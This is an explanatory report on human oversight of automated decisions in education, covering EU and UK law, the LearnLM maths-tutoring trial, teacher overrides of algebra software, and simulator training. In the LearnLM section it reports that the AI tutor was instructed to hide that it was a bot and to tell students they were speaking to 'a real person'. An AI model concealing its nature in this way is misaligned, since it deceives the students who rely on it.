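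The judgment matters for education because schools and colleges often buy their software from outside. Suppose a testing company runs the scoring program and sends the apprentice's score of 46 to the college, which fails nearly everybody the company scores below 50. The company can't safely say that the decision is the college's, because if the college draws strongly on the score, the score itself may be the automated decision. The company would then need one of the three exceptions. The Court was dealing with credit and contracts, so extending the judgment to exams is plausible but not settled.

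Courts will also have to work out what "strongly" means. If the assessor confirms 198 of 200 recommended fails, that looks like OQ's case, in which the outcome nearly always followed the score. But so few overrides could also mean that the software is good. His written reasons and records of whether he opened the portfolios and how long he spent on them would be better evidence.

A human signature at the end of the process therefore doesn't automatically keep the earlier steps outside Article 22. A supplier that wants to stay outside the article has an interest in how its customers use the score, but has little control over them.

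### The proposal to change Article 22

The European Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. *Beyond Simplification*, an analysis by EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, objects that the rewrite would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. It also objects that an organisation could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision.

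The change to the contract exception would matter most to private colleges. At present, the fact that assessors can mark portfolios counts against a claim that automated marking is necessary. Under the proposal, that fact alone would no longer defeat the claim, so a college could more easily make automated marking a normal part of its courses. EDRi fears that human intervention would become a formality. Supporters of simplification could reply that the person affected could still ask for a human and contest the result, and that under the existing text organisations have to employ people to add signatures that help nobody. This reply is reasonable where complaints are easy and fast, but a right to contest the result is not enough for an apprentice who has just lost her job because of a fail.

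The Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate, seems to have resisted the changes to Article 22 of the GDPR. Its presidency circulated a revised text, the *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), on 20 February 2026. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the Council's first compromise because it appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. The governments agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October, as announced in the Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Society for Computers & Law's summary of that position, *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, covers several amendments to the GDPR and mentions none to Article 22.

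A missing item in a summary is weak evidence, and the European Parliament also has a say. Talks with the Parliament were to begin once its members had agreed on a position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The existing Article 22 was therefore still the law in late October 2026, and SCHUFA was the leading judgment on what counts as a decision.

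### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the British version with Articles 22A to 22D. The change took effect on 5 February 2026 (Leiu, 2026, *Automated decision-making*). The regulator, long known as the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes the reform as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy, *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*).

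So a British college no longer has to find one of the old exceptions before it lets software fail an apprentice. It needs a lawful basis for using her data, as it does for any other use. It must also tell her about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter restrictions, similar to the European ones, still apply if the decision uses sensitive data, for example if the scoring software takes account of the apprentice's dyslexia or a medical condition.

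The reform makes more of the protection depend on the apprentice herself. In the EU, the college has to justify the automated decision in advance, whereas in Britain she has to realise that something may be wrong and say so. ICO guidance from before the reform gave reasons to expect many such challenges to succeed against machine-learning systems. The person may be unlike the people in the training data, as an apprentice might be if she learned part of her trade abroad and documents her work differently. Or a design choice may be questionable, for example if the software groups completion times into broad bands and she falls just on the wrong side of a boundary.

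The British text now defines a decision as solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone who applies this test must also consider how far profiling produced the decision. A separate rule for law enforcement in the Data Protection Act, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), uses the same definition but counts a legal effect only if it is adverse. The general rule also counts legal effects that are not adverse, so an automated pass, like an automated fail, may be a significant decision. This is sensible for nurses and electricians, because someone who is wrongly passed can injure people.

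The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* requires a person who can exercise real influence over the decision before it is applied, and who has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. It contrasts this with a token gesture or "rubber stamp". The timing excludes people who only designed the software or set the pass mark, because they didn't have this apprentice's case in front of them. It also excludes an appeal officer who sees the case a month later. He may give her the human intervention that the law promises, but his review doesn't make the original decision less automated.

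Older guidance helps to judge whether the click counts as human involvement. Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?*, a process isn't solely automated if somebody weighs up and interprets the machine's result before applying it. Its example of a solely automated decision is a factory worker's pay for each shift, which follows automatically from data about his productivity. An assessor who compares the 46 with the portfolio and concludes that the software has undervalued the work or valued it correctly has interpreted the result, whereas one who copies the 46 into the register has only applied it.

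Under the ICO's earlier guidance, a system falls outside the rules on solely automated decisions only if every decision has meaningful human involvement, so spot checks are not enough. If a college has 200 apprentices and an assessor carefully reviews 20 of them, the other 180 results remain solely automated. Each of those 180 people is still entitled to the legal safeguards, though the sample may be a good way to find faults in the software.

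The rules apply to more in education than exam results. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM* lists areas in which a decision may have a significant effect, and under access to education it gives awarding grades and personalised learning as examples. A program that gives a pupil one easier exercise is very unlikely to have such an effect, but one that keeps her on easier work until she can no longer enter the advanced exam might.

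Colleges don't yet have the ICO's final guidance on automated decisions. The ICO opened a consultation on its revised guidance on 31 March 2026, according to its *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), and closed it on 29 May. Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* expected the final version in the summer. The ICO later gave the date as winter 2026, and its *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the guidance as forthcoming on 13 November. Mondaq also reports that since 12 May the ICO has had a legal duty to prepare a code of practice on AI and automated decisions. Courts will have to take the code into account in relevant cases, but it probably won't take effect before 2027.

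### The apprentice's fail under each law

The table shows how the law would probably treat the apprentice's fail, depending on what the assessor did. The AI Act column applies from December 2027, and the GDPR column applies if her college is in the EU.

| What the assessor did | AI Act | EU GDPR | UK law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed forty fails in ten minutes without opening a portfolio | High-risk; doubtful whether oversight is effective | Solely automated; college needs an exception | Solely automated; safeguards apply |
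| Read the evidence, was free to refuse, and agreed with the software | High-risk; oversight works as intended | Outside Article 22, unless the score itself counts as the decision | Outside the special rules |
| Read the evidence, but had orders never to depart from the score | High-risk; overseer lacks authority | Solely automated; college needs an exception | Solely automated; safeguards apply |
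| Looked at nothing, but could reverse the fail if she complained | High-risk; may be enough if proportionate to the risk | Solely automated; college needs an exception | Solely automated; safeguards apply |

The software is high-risk in every row because it evaluates learning outcomes whatever the assessor does. The AI Act requires the supplier to build a system that the assessor can oversee, and the college to give the job to a suitable person. If both did so, one careless click by the assessor doesn't clearly break any rule in Article 14, and the article doesn't cancel the fail. Forty careless clicks in ten minutes are stronger evidence against the college, since an authority could infer that it had given him too little time or training. The apprentice can ask under Article 86 for an explanation of the software's role and the main elements of the decision.

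Under data protection law, the question is how her particular fail was decided. If the assessor confirmed it without opening anything, she has a strong case that the software alone decided. An EU college must then show that a contract, a law or her explicit consent allowed this, and it probably won't be able to. A British college may have acted lawfully, but must offer her the required safeguards. In both the EU and Britain, the person who reviews the case afterwards must be able to change the result. Under the ICO's earlier guidance, the reviewer should also consider all the relevant data, including anything she wants to tell him, so a second click on the same screen isn't enough.

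Reading the evidence isn't sufficient, as the example of the assessor who followed orders shows. He may know the portfolio better than anybody else in the college, and he may have written in the margin that 46 is too low, but he has no real influence over the decision if his manager doesn't let him act on that opinion.

If the assessor read everything and agreed with the software, the decision is no longer solely automated, and the apprentice loses the special right under these provisions to human intervention and to contest the result. The law treats the assessor's review as sufficient protection. It may be, but attentive assessors also make mistakes, so she still depends on the college's ordinary appeals procedure. Canada's directive avoids this loss of rights by covering systems that only make recommendations.

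The two European laws differ most clearly when a reviewer can only reverse a fail afterwards. This arrangement may satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act, because somebody can override the software, but Article 22 of the GDPR may still forbid the decision because nobody was involved when the software made it. A college that reads only the AI Act could conclude that a human on the loop is enough and break the GDPR.

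### Irreversible decisions under both routes

The AI Act applies rules according to the software's purpose, while data protection law applies them according to how automated a decision is and how significant its effect is. Neither starts with whether a decision can be undone, and neither has a direct counterpart to UNESCO's recommendation that humans make the final determination when effects are irreversible.

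Under Article 7 of the AI Act, when the Commission considers adding a use to Annex III, it must take into account how easily people can correct or reverse the outcome. It may not regard harm to health, safety or fundamental rights as easily reversible. This affects which kinds of software the EU will regulate in future, but does not tell an assessor how to decide on a particular fail.

In data protection law, permanence can help to show that an effect is significant, and the EU guidelines of 2018 mention a prolonged or permanent impact among the signs. But a decision can be significant without being permanent, as when a college suspends a student for a fortnight just before her exams. An irreversible act also may not be a decision about a person. If an AI agent permanently deletes a college's archive of old portfolios, a student who needed hers for an appeal loses her evidence, but the deletion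 is probably not a decision about any individual student, and point 3 of Annex III doesn't list file storage.

Much of the training of AI models also falls outside these rules. Article 14 covers oversight of a system while it is in use, so it doesn't treat an engineer who approves changes to a training run as an overseer, even if those changes later can't be separated. In its earlier guidance, the ICO likewise says that using someone's data to train an AI system doesn't normally count as a solely automated decision with a significant effect on that person. A company that trains its marking software on last year's portfolios must still obey the rest of data protection law, but it doesn't need a person to make a decision about each former apprentice.

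The lack of an irreversibility rule matters most for the timing of human review. Under the British rules, and under the EU's contract and consent exceptions, human intervention is a safeguard the apprentice can use after the software has decided. If the college reports her fail on Monday and her employer ends her contract on Friday, a successful review the following month comes too late to save her job. The college could prevent this by holding back every recommended fail until an assessor has read the portfolio. For most EU colleges, that is also the safest way to stay outside Article 22. A British college may release the result at once if it offers her the safeguards.

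## Tutors who approve every message an AI writes: the LearnLM trial

In a trial in five British secondary schools, human tutors decided whether to approve each message an AI tutor wrote. Google ran the trial with Eedi, a company with an online maths platform, from 13 May to 30 June 2025. The two companies published the results in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025). The 165 students were 13 to 15 years old. The AI tutor was LearnLM, a version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model adapted for teaching, and the 17 human tutors who supervised it were all qualified teachers.

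Under Inria's rule of thumb, a teacher would need only an overview of software that gives hints. Google and Eedi supervised their software more closely because language models can invent facts and the readers were children.

### From a wrong answer to an approved message

A student on Eedi works through short units of multiple-choice questions. Each question has one right answer and three wrong ones, and each wrong answer corresponds to a common misconception. When a student in the tutoring group got the first question of a unit wrong, the platform alerted a team of tutors on call, and one of them opened a chat. A supervised session then went like this:

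1. The platform sent LearnLM the question, the student's wrong answer, an explanation of the likely misconception, her year group and a prediction of how well she would do. It also instructed LearnLM to ask short guiding questions and never give the answer.
2. LearnLM drafted a message, which went to the tutor.
3. The tutor approved the draft, edited it or wrote a new one. The standard was that she would be satisfied to send the message as her own.
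4. Only then did the student see it. She replied, and LearnLM drafted the next message.

After the chat, the student tried the same question again.

Each draft went to a tutor who could refuse it and knew enough mathematics to judge it, so human validation was possible. But the procedure couldn't guarantee that she examined each draft before approving it.

Students saw the same screen whether the tutor was writing or supervising LearnLM. When they agreed to take part, the researchers told them that tutors might rely on AI. But LearnLM was instructed to hide that it was a bot, and one of its sample replies for rude students was a reminder that they were speaking to "a real person". This claim is partly true while a tutor approves every message, but it would be false if a school removed the tutor and kept the instructions.

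### Two rounds of random assignment

The researchers randomly assigned 91 students to receive a pre-written hint after a wrong answer and 74 to receive tutoring, for the whole seven weeks. Each time a student in the tutoring group began a session, the platform randomly decided whether the tutor would write to the student directly or supervise LearnLM, so a student could get both kinds of tutoring even within the same hour. Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes* incorrectly describes a random choice among all three kinds of help within each session.

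Students switched back and forth between the two kinds of tutoring, which let the researchers compare both on the same people and learn more from a small trial. But the researchers couldn't measure the effect of a whole term with one kind of tutoring. The tutors switched too, and three of the five the researchers interviewed said they had learned something about teaching from LearnLM's drafts. If they used what they learned when they tutored alone, the trial would understate the difference between the two kinds of session.

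### What the tutors changed

LearnLM drafted 3,617 messages. The tutors approved 2,691 unchanged (74.4 per cent) and edited or rewrote the other 926. The figure in the paper's summary, 76.4 per cent, also counts drafts in which a tutor changed only one or two characters, usually to remove an emoji. The median edit changed 59 characters.

After the trial, a Gemini model sorted the edits by apparent purpose, and researchers and tutors checked its work. They classified 44.3 per cent of the edits as changes to the pace of the conversation. LearnLM tended to keep asking questions after a student had found the answer, and one tutor described children who knew what they were doing and just wanted to leave. In one example, LearnLM asked a student with the right answer to explain it, and the tutor replaced the request with a short explanation.

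Another 33.6 per cent of edits made a message clearer or more accurate in its context. One tutor removed a question about what 20 minus 0 meant and instead asked, "So how many students are in the class?" A further 19.5 per cent changed the tone. LearnLM had no record of earlier sessions, so only the tutor could greet a student as someone she had helped before.

The tutors' review changed about a quarter of what students read, mostly for reasons that had little to do with mistakes. The approval rate doesn't measure accuracy, because even a tutor who looked at a message closely enough to delete an emoji may not have checked the arithmetic.

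### Errors that tutors may have approved

The researchers report five factual errors and no harmful content. LearnLM wrote that a student had given 2 as the highest common factor of 6 and 9, when she had said 3. It also put a Chinese word into an English sentence, referred to three numbers when there were two, and twice misstated a student's answer to a probability question or what the answer meant. The tutors corrected all five errors before the students saw them.

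The paper reports these errors as 0.1 per cent of 3,617 drafts. But according to its appendix on the tutors' edits, tutors flagged errors while classifying the changes in only the 926 modified drafts. The search left out the other 2,691 drafts, so it would have missed any wrong statement that a tutor approved unchanged.

The share of LearnLM's errors that the tutors caught is therefore unknown. The published figure would be five whether LearnLM made five errors and the tutors caught them all, or it made ten and the tutors approved the other five. The tutors may well have missed very few, since the messages were short and the mathematics was easy for them. They could also have missed harmful content, of which they reported none, but a tutor is less likely to overlook an obscene message than a wrong digit.

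Someone could largely close this gap by reading the approved messages, which would take about 15 hours at 20 seconds each. Planting known errors among the drafts, as Mitchell and colleagues propose for AI agents, would directly measure how often tutors catch errors. But in a live chat a missed error would reach a child, so adults would have to play the students in that test.

No More Marking's *Maybe LLM tutors might be able to work*, a favourable assessment from a company that works on marking writing, estimates how many errors students would see without supervision at the reported error rate. A student who received 50 messages in every maths lesson, five lessons a week for 35 weeks, would see about 12 errors a year. Fifty messages is a lot, since a typical supervised session in the trial had about eight turns, but the drafts contained at least five errors, so the rate could be higher. LearnLM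 is also an old model now, and a newer one may make fewer or different mistakes.

### How much the students learned

The table gives the success rates after each kind of help, adjusted for how well the students did before the trial. The ranges are 95 per cent credible intervals, meaning each has a 95 per cent probability of containing the true value if the researchers' statistical model is right.

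| Outcome | Pre-written hint | Human tutor alone | LearnLM, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question right on the second attempt | 65.4% (63.8–66.9) | 91.2% (88.5–93.6) | 93.0% (90.4–95.3) |
| Any later question in the unit right | 86.8% (85.7–88.0) | 94.9% (92.6–96.8) | 95.4% (93.1–97.1) |
| First question on the next topic right | 56.2% (54.2–58.2) | 60.7% (55.8–65.4) | 66.2% (61.1–71.2) |

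Both kinds of tutoring clearly beat the hints on the first two measures and differed little from each other. Performance on the next topic is a more demanding test, because the student answers a new question without help. Supervised LearnLM was 5.5 percentage points ahead of the human tutors on this test, with an interval from −1.4 to +12.4. The researchers estimated a 93.6 per cent probability that it was better. That is encouraging, but the data are also compatible with no advantage or a small disadvantage.

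In a press release, Eedi claimed that AI tutoring with a human in the loop "outperforms" human-only support, which is more than this interval can establish. Eedi was more careful in *Launched*, its announcement of a second trial, where it called the findings "signposts, not conclusions".

The result for the next topic also leaves out students who didn't go on to the next unit the same day. It covers 328 of the 467 supervised sessions (70 per cent) and 376 of the 504 sessions with a human tutor alone (75 per cent). If supervised sessions took longer and the weaker students ran out of time, the remaining students would do better on average than the whole group. The difference between 70 and 75 per cent may be chance, but if it isn't, it could account for part of the 5.5-point advantage, which is already uncertain.

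### What the supervision added

Every tutored student had a human tutor, who either wrote the messages or approved the ones LearnLM drafted. The trial can therefore show what happens when LearnLM drafts for a tutor, but not what the tutor added to LearnLM, because there was no group in which LearnLM wrote to students unsupervised.

The tutors may have contributed a lot. They changed a quarter of the messages, and each change also affected later drafts, because LearnLM received the whole conversation before writing each one. Even the drafts that tutors approved unchanged often followed messages they had already corrected. The approval rate in this trial therefore doesn't show how well LearnLM would have done unsupervised, when it would have had to continue from its own mistakes.

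The tutors may also have added little, since most drafts went out untouched and many edits were trivial. Some edits may have reduced learning. Bibi Groot, who led the research for Eedi, suspects that LearnLM did well because it made students reason for themselves, while experienced teachers tended to find the misconception and fix it as fast as possible. Her colleague Craig Barton reports this explanation in Eedi's newsletter *AI in Education #7*. If she is right, a tutor who let a student stop early may have removed some of the questions that would have helped the student learn. But the student might otherwise have given up, as several tutors feared. Only a comparison with unsupervised sessions could show whether the edits helped or hurt learning.

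### Several students at once

Supervision is more attractive to schools if one tutor can supervise more students than she could teach alone. In the survey after the trial, 14 of 17 tutors (82.4 per cent) chose "supporting multiple students at the same time" as LearnLM's most useful feature, and all five interviewed tutors mentioned it. One said she was disappointed when she got a session without AI suggestions.

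The researchers couldn't measure this in the classroom, because tutors moved between the two kinds of session within the same hour. They later ran a small simulation in which six tutors taught and six others played students. A new chat began every minute until the tutor pressed a help button or left a student waiting for more than a minute.

Tutors working alone handled an average of 2.3 chats at once, and tutors supervising LearnLM handled 3.5. Supervised chats lasted longer, at 5.1 minutes compared with 3.9, so the estimated number of chats per hour rose only from 35 to 41, and the estimated cost per chat fell from £1.00 to £0.86. These figures are rough. According to the paper's text, the chat lengths come from the simulation, but according to the table's caption, they come from the main trial.

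The researchers don't report the time spent on each message, but if each of 41 chats an hour needs eight approvals, the tutor has roughly 11 seconds per message. In that time she has to read the student's reply, check the draft and perhaps rewrite it. This may be enough for one line about factors, but it leaves little time to check again. The published results give a single approval rate for the seven weeks, so they don't show whether tutors approved more drafts when they were busy or as they came to trust LearnLM. Either pattern could be a sign of automation bias.

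### Trials with the same supervision, less, or none

Eedi and Google DeepMind began a second trial in April 2026. Brazão registered it as *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026) and planned for 1,200 students in ten British schools, and Eedi later gave the number as 1,525. One group gets fixed content, another gets human tutors alone, and two get an AI tutor, which in one of them also receives the student's learning history. The trial fixes two weaknesses of the first by keeping each student with one kind of help throughout and measuring progress with an independent maths test.

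In the second trial, tutors review every message in both AI groups, so it can't show what their review adds either. Eedi first promised results for summer 2026 and then for September, but none seem to have appeared by early December.

Eedi nevertheless plans to move its tutors from in the loop to on the loop, with software that alerts a human moderator when a conversation goes off track. Groot told the education news site The 74 that the company's tutors "just cannot have conversations with thousands of students at once" (*AI tutors, with a little human help, offer ‘reliable’ instruction, study finds*). Alerts might work well for student frustration, the most common reason to edit, because frustrated students often show it. They would work less well for the factual errors, because software may not flag a chat in which the AI misquotes a student's answer but nothing else seems wrong.

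A larger trial is already testing Eedi with less supervision. *Bridging the Gap* (Goel, 2026), the trial plan registered for Harvard University, says that the AI opens a dialogue after a wrong answer and a live human tutor joins when the student asks for help. The plan doesn't mention anyone approving the AI's messages, and a student who doesn't realise that the AI has misled her has no reason to call the tutor. The trial covers about 15,000 students in 28 British schools and runs until June 2027. The comparison group continues with ordinary teaching, so the trial will measure the effect of the whole package.

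Other researchers have tested AI tutors without having a person approve each message, and their results differ. *StudentBench* (2026) reports that AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains for people preparing for the GRE, a graduate admissions exam. In Sierra Leone, teachers used Gemini's Guided Learning feature in half of their weekly maths lessons for eight weeks. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports that the teachers' students improved by 0.258 standard deviations more than the comparison group. The teachers led the lessons, which is much looser supervision than approving each message.

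*One Click Away* describes a two-year trial in which students in 18 Tennessee middle schools used Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. By the second year they were progressing faster in maths than the comparison group, but the researchers doubted that the AI was the reason, according to Chalkbeat's *AI can help students learn new material*. Students used Khanmigo on only about a third of the days they worked in Khan Academy, and many of them sent off-topic messages or tried to get it to reveal the answers. The researchers suggested that human attention might matter most.

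In the LearnLM trial, 44.3 per cent of the tutors' edits changed the pace, and a Cambridge experiment with 149 sixth formers gives some support to their concern about pacing. News Anyway's *AI maths tutor keeps sixth formers working harder* (2026) reports that, after working on very hard maths problems, 19.2 per cent of students with an AI tutor felt stressed, compared with 5.8 per cent of those with a human tutor. Megan Ennion, who led the study, said that a chatbot is worse than a teacher at reading how a student responds to a challenge. The evidence is modest because the experiment lasted only one session in one college.

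These trials used different software, students and tests, and none compared the same AI tutor with and without a person approving its messages. By November 2026, AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) counted 52 studies that could show the causal effects of generative AI in education, up from 20 in March. It still called the evidence sparse.

Without waiting for that comparison, the British government is seeking AI tutoring tools that could support up to 450,000 disadvantaged pupils a year, and it hopes to offer successful ones nationally from 2027. The Department for Education's *Edtech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools* says the tools will be tested in schools "under teacher supervision" but doesn't say whether a teacher would approve messages or only be in the room. If each pupil had one chat a week and tutors approved every message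 at the pace of Eedi's simulation, reviewing them would take about 11,000 tutor hours a week.

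## Instructors who overrule tutoring software and simulators

In the LearnLM trial, a tutor had to approve each message before it reached a student. Most tutoring software and training simulators instead set the exercises and judge the results themselves, and the instructor steps in only when she thinks she should, which puts her on the loop. Studies of American algebra lessons and of a simulated brain operation in Montreal give some idea of when this helps the learner.

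### How Cognitive Tutor Algebra I moves students on

Cognitive Tutor Algebra I is a school course from the American company Carnegie Learning. It combines a textbook with a practice program built on *mastery learning*, in which a student moves on to new material only after mastering the skills she is working on. Such programs measure a student's skills, give her problems to match, and use her answers to update the measurements and choose what comes next, according to *The Role of Mastery Learning in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (2017).

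The course consists of units, such as "Systems of Linear Equations", and each unit contains several sections. Israni, Sales and Pane (2018), in *Mastery Learning in Practice*, describe four ways in which a student's work on a section can end:

- **Mastery.** The software estimates that she has learned every skill in the section and moves her to the next one.
- **Promotion.** She has used up the section's problems without mastering the skills, and the software moves her on anyway.
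- **Reassignment.** Her teacher moves her to another section, which may be later or earlier in the course.
- **Stopping.** The school year ends, or she stops using the program for some other reason.

The teacher can override the software through reassignment, whatever the software estimates about the student's skills. If she does nothing, the software moves each student along by itself.

Israni and colleagues studied the program's records from a large trial by RAND, an American research institute. The trial ran from 2007 to 2010, according to Sales and Pane (2018). RAND randomly assigned schools to use the course or continue their usual algebra teaching. It found no effect in the first year. In the second year, with new students, students in high schools that used the course scored a fifth of a standard deviation higher on the final test.

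Eighteen of the high schools that used the course had records complete enough to analyse. These records cover 4,460 students, and the table shows how the students' work on each section ended.

| How the section ended | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mastery | 113,374 (84.7%) | 79,874 (80.8%) |
| Promotion by the software | 17,561 (13.1%) | 14,477 (14.7%) |
| Reassignment by the teacher | 1,082 (0.8%) | 2,042 (2.1%) |
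| Student stopped | 1,796 (1.3%) | 2,412 (2.4%) |

Over the two years, the software moved students on without mastery about ten times as often as teachers did. A struggling student whose teacher left her alone might therefore have worked through the remaining problems and still moved on without mastering the section.

This software is much older than conversational tutors such as LearnLM. The records are useful evidence of how teachers use an override, but they can't show whether teachers should trust the decisions of a program sold today.

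### Why teachers moved students early

Teachers seem to have reassigned students for several reasons. Some wanted a student to catch up. In about 40 per cent of reassignments in Texas, Kentucky and Michigan, where most took place, at least three quarters of the student's classmates had already finished the section. In the second year, teachers in Texas often moved many students out of the same section on the same day, apparently to keep the class together. Teachers in Michigan moved almost everybody out of certain sections that year, which suggests they didn't think those sections were worth the time.

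In the first year, 991 of the 1,082 reassignments happened between January and June. Israni and colleagues suggest that teachers may have been preparing students for state tests, or may have needed a few months to learn the program.

Overrides in these schools seem to have had little to do with individual students, although they should let someone who knows the student correct the software. In the second year, differences between schools accounted for 43 per cent of the variation in reassignment, differences between states for another 21 per cent, and differences between students for 1 per cent. Teachers were probably often following a school's policy or a state's timetable when they made these changes.

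Holstein, Aleven and Rummel report in *A Conceptual Framework for Human–AI Hybrid Adaptivity in Education* that teachers often struggle to let students work at their own pace while under outside pressure to keep the class on schedule. Many move slower students forward manually, sometimes knowing that this may harm the students' learning.

### What happened to their test scores

Israni and colleagues compared students whom a teacher had reassigned at least once with classmates she had never reassigned. The reassigned students scored 0.15 standard deviations lower on the final algebra test, with a margin of error of 0.06. The regression adjusted for students' scores on an earlier test, race, sex, school grade, special educational needs, and whether they were learning English or qualified for cheaper school meals.

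A student in the middle of the group who lost that much would fall behind about six more students in every hundred. The loss is about three quarters of what an average student gained from the whole course in its second year.

Teachers didn't choose these students at random, so the difference may have existed before they stepped in. Suppose a girl's parents separate in February. She stops doing homework and gets stuck on a section, and her teacher moves her on so that she can rejoin the class. In May she does badly on the test. The records show only the early move and the low score, but the trouble at home may have caused both. Adjusting for her score on an earlier test wouldn't account for the separation if she took that test before it happened.

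The bias could also make 0.15 an underestimate of the harm. If a teacher mostly moves students who she thinks can cope without the extra practice, those students would have done better than their classmates anyway.

Israni and colleagues estimated how much a hidden difference of this kind could matter. Of the factors they measured, the earlier test score was the most important predictor of both reassignment and final scores. If they had missed an equally important factor, the margin of error would grow from 0.06 to 0.14, and the true effect could lie anywhere between −0.29 and −0.01. A less important hidden factor would widen the margin only to 0.07. Hidden differences could therefore explain much of the result, but only very strong ones could explain all of it.

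The number of moves is another reason for caution. Students whom teachers reassigned twice did about as badly as those reassigned once (−0.16 compared with −0.15). If every early move did the same harm, students moved twice should have done worse. The estimates are rough, but they fit the possibility that part of the gap was there from the start.

Comparing classmates is also of little use when a teacher moves her whole class, because no students stay behind. The estimate therefore mostly covers students whom a teacher singled out, and changes made for everybody may have worked better. In the second year, when the course raised scores, some schools rearranged its units to suit their own syllabus, and teachers reassigned students more than twice as often. Since RAND didn't randomly choose which schools would rearrange the course, nobody can tell whether doing so contributed to the better results.

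The effect was negative in most classrooms and positive in some, and its standard deviation across classrooms was 0.18, which is larger than the average effect. If the effects followed a bell curve, students in about one classroom in five would have benefited. The average alone does not justify taking the override away from teachers. A fair test would have to randomly assign which teachers can override the software.

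### Levels of machine support in a simulator

In a flight or ship simulator, an instructor has more to overrule than the choice of the next exercise. The simulator may also measure what the trainee does, grade it, and change the weather or the opponent during the exercise. Van Oijen separates these jobs into five levels in *Augmented Intelligence for Instructional Systems in Simulation-based Training*. He works at the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre and has mainly military training in mind. The table applies his levels to an invented exercise in which a trainee fighter pilot must intercept another aircraft.

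| Level | What the machine does | In the interception |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Activity perception | Recognises what the trainee is doing | Registers that he has begun the interception |
| 2. Performance measurement | Calculates figures about how he does it | Times his first turn and tracks his distance from the target |
| 3. Performance assessment | Compares the figures with a standard | Rates the turn as too late |
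| 4. Instructional planning | Proposes what to do next | Proposes a repeat against a slower opponent |
| 5. Adaptation | Changes the exercise | Slows the opponent down |

The levels form a cycle, because the changed exercise produces new behaviour for the machine to measure. Designers can assign any of the five levels to the machine and leave the rest to the instructor. If the machine only measures, the instructor sees figures on a screen and judges the turn himself. If it performs all five levels, the instructor has no part in the cycle.

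These levels show how much work the machine does, but not who has the final say. A program that proposes a slower opponent may wait for the instructor to agree, which puts him in the loop, or may slow the opponent after ten seconds unless he objects, which puts him on the loop. Both versions reach level 4 or 5, so a college that buys a simulator has to ask separately which one it uses.

It also matters whether the instructor overrides only the exercise or also the assessment behind it. Suppose the trainee turned late because the instructor had told him over the radio to wait. The software didn't process the radio message, so it rated the turn as poor and slowed the opponent down. The instructor can restore the opponent's speed in a second. But if he doesn't also correct the rating, it stays in the trainee's profile and may affect the exercises the software proposes next week. Instructors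 who can override an exercise should therefore also be able to correct the assessment that led to it.

Van Oijen reports that systems covering the full cycle are still rare in simulation-based training, especially in complex fields such as the military. Experienced instructors know things about the task, the trainee and ways of teaching that are hard to express in a program, and it isn't always possible to define adequate performance in numbers. Ordinary training sessions often produce too little data for a learning algorithm.

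Some parts of the cycle are further along. He cites one system that learned from examples of good and bad performance in air combat exercises and largely agreed with a human grader, and another that adjusts a computer-controlled opponent to the trainee's measured skill. Agreement with a grader is useful, but it is weak evidence of how a system would handle unusual cases such as the radio message, where an instructor's judgement matters most.

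Maritime instructors also expect to keep their role. *From Tutor to Co-Instructor* draws on interviews with twelve people with long experience of training and assessment on ship simulators. It proposes three types of training, "AI supported", "AI augmented" and "AI instructed", and considers what AI could do before, during and after an exercise. For instance, when a cadet practises bringing a tanker into harbour, software might set up the wind and traffic beforehand and list the cadet's mistakes afterwards. The instructor would decide whether to stop the exercise before a collision or let it happen so that the cadet learns from it.

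The names of the three types suggest a growing role for the machine, but the researchers conclude that AI supports instructors rather than replacing them. Interviews are a good way to learn what instructors want and fear, but they can't show whether cadets would learn more under one type than another. People whose jobs are at stake may also be inclined to think they are needed.

### A surgical trial with three kinds of instruction

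*Artificial Intelligence–Augmented Human Instruction and Surgical Simulation Performance* (Giglio, Albeloushi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of what an instructor's own judgement adds. The researchers taught 88 medical students at McGill University in Montreal to remove a brain tumour on a virtual reality simulator, and analysed the results of 87.

The simulator's software rated each student's performance every 0.2 seconds on a scale from −1 (novice) to 1 (expert). It used five measurements: the risk of bleeding, the risk of injury to healthy tissue, the distance between the tips of the two instruments, and the force applied with each. When a measurement differed from the expert benchmark by more than one standard deviation for over a second, the software registered an error. The student then received advice in one of three ways:

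- For 30 students, the software spoke the advice itself.
- For 29, a coloured signal alerted a neurosurgical resident, a doctor training to be a neurosurgeon, who read out the software's exact words.
- For 28, a resident received the same signals but chose what to say.

A resident who may only read out a script is like an assessor ordered never to depart from the software's score. Both are present at every decision but can't change any of them. Including such residents let Giglio and colleagues separate the effect of a person's presence from the effect of letting that person decide. The LearnLM trial couldn't separate these effects because it had no unsupervised group.

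Each student attended one 90-minute session. They practised the operation six times, for five minutes each time, and received advice only on the second to fifth attempts. They then performed a longer, more realistic operation without advice.

| | Software's voice | Resident with the software's words | Resident with own words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students analysed | 30 | 29 | 28 |
| Average score in the realistic operation | −0.35 | −0.32 | −0.14 |
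| 95% confidence interval | −0.45 to −0.24 | −0.43 to −0.21 | −0.25 to −0.04 |

Students whose resident chose the words scored 0.20 points higher than those who heard the software (confidence interval 0.06 to 0.34). They also scored 0.18 points higher than students whose resident read from the script, but this difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049). Their risk of causing bleeding and injury was lower than that of the students who heard the software.

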